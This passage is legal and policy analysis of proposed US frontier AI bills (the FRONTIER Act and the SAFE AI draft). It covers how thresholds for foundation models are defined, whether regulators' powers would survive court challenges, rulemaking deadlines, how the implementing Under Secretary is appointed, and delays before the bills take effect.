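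Altman and Brockman were proposing an agreement among companies, not a statutory definition, and perplexity may work well enough among people who want to cooperate. It is also a poor measure of danger, since a model that predicts the text of novels very well may have learned nothing about viruses. Like compute, it would work best in a statute as a first filter before direct tests of dangerous abilities.

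### What would hold up in court

If Congress leaves the line to a regulator, a company that ends up on the wrong side will sue. After *Loper Bright*, the regulator's best protection is an express power to draw the line. The July text gives the Under Secretary that power for the thresholds and for deciding which modifications to a model are "substantial", but not for defining "foundation model" or "catastrophic risk". Judges would therefore decide whether a model trained only on genomes is a foundation model, or whether a thousand small thefts are a single incident.

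Stated criteria give judges something to check and help rebut the argument that Congress has handed over its lawmaking power. Courts require only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for lacking one since 1935. The FRONTIER Act's instructions on thresholds easily satisfy that test. The SAFE AI draft's power over the growth of capabilities needs criteria more because it would let an agency set the speed of a whole industry. A company would certainly invoke the major questions doctrine against it, and the draft answers that challenge fairly well by explicitly naming growth in capabilities. Hashim and colleagues add that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, but that reading relies on the words about human oversight, and a power to require supervision less clearly authorizes a ban.

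Deadlines matter because a regulator that never acts leaves a broad law without limits, as companies found while they waited for Europe's guidelines on high-risk systems. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) calls the bill's rulemaking authority "narrow" and lists three sets of rules due within 180 days. That deadline covers the rules for licensing verifiers but not the first license. Very large developers must hire a verifier within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to do the work, so an Under Secretary who licensed nobody could postpone independent verification indefinitely.

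According to the post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the July bill relies heavily on the Under Secretary but creates the position in a single line of the definitions. That line lets the Secretary of Commerce fill it alone. The Constitution allows department heads to appoint lesser officials but requires the Senate's consent for the most senior ones. A company under investigation could argue that an official who writes binding rules for the industry needs the Senate's consent. The government would reply that the Secretary supervises the Under Secretary, which is probably enough, but Congress could avoid the dispute by creating the office properly.

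Under the SAFE AI draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. By then, the largest training runs would be nearly ten times larger if they kept growing at the rate Epoch AI found. In the meantime, the government would have to rely on the emergency power before CAISI had written the standards meant to show when a model is dangerous. Rushed standards would be easier to overturn, since courts set aside rules when an agency has not explained its choices or answered serious objections. Congress could shorten the delay by writing provisional standards into the bill, but that would fix in statute the details it wanted to leave to the regulator.
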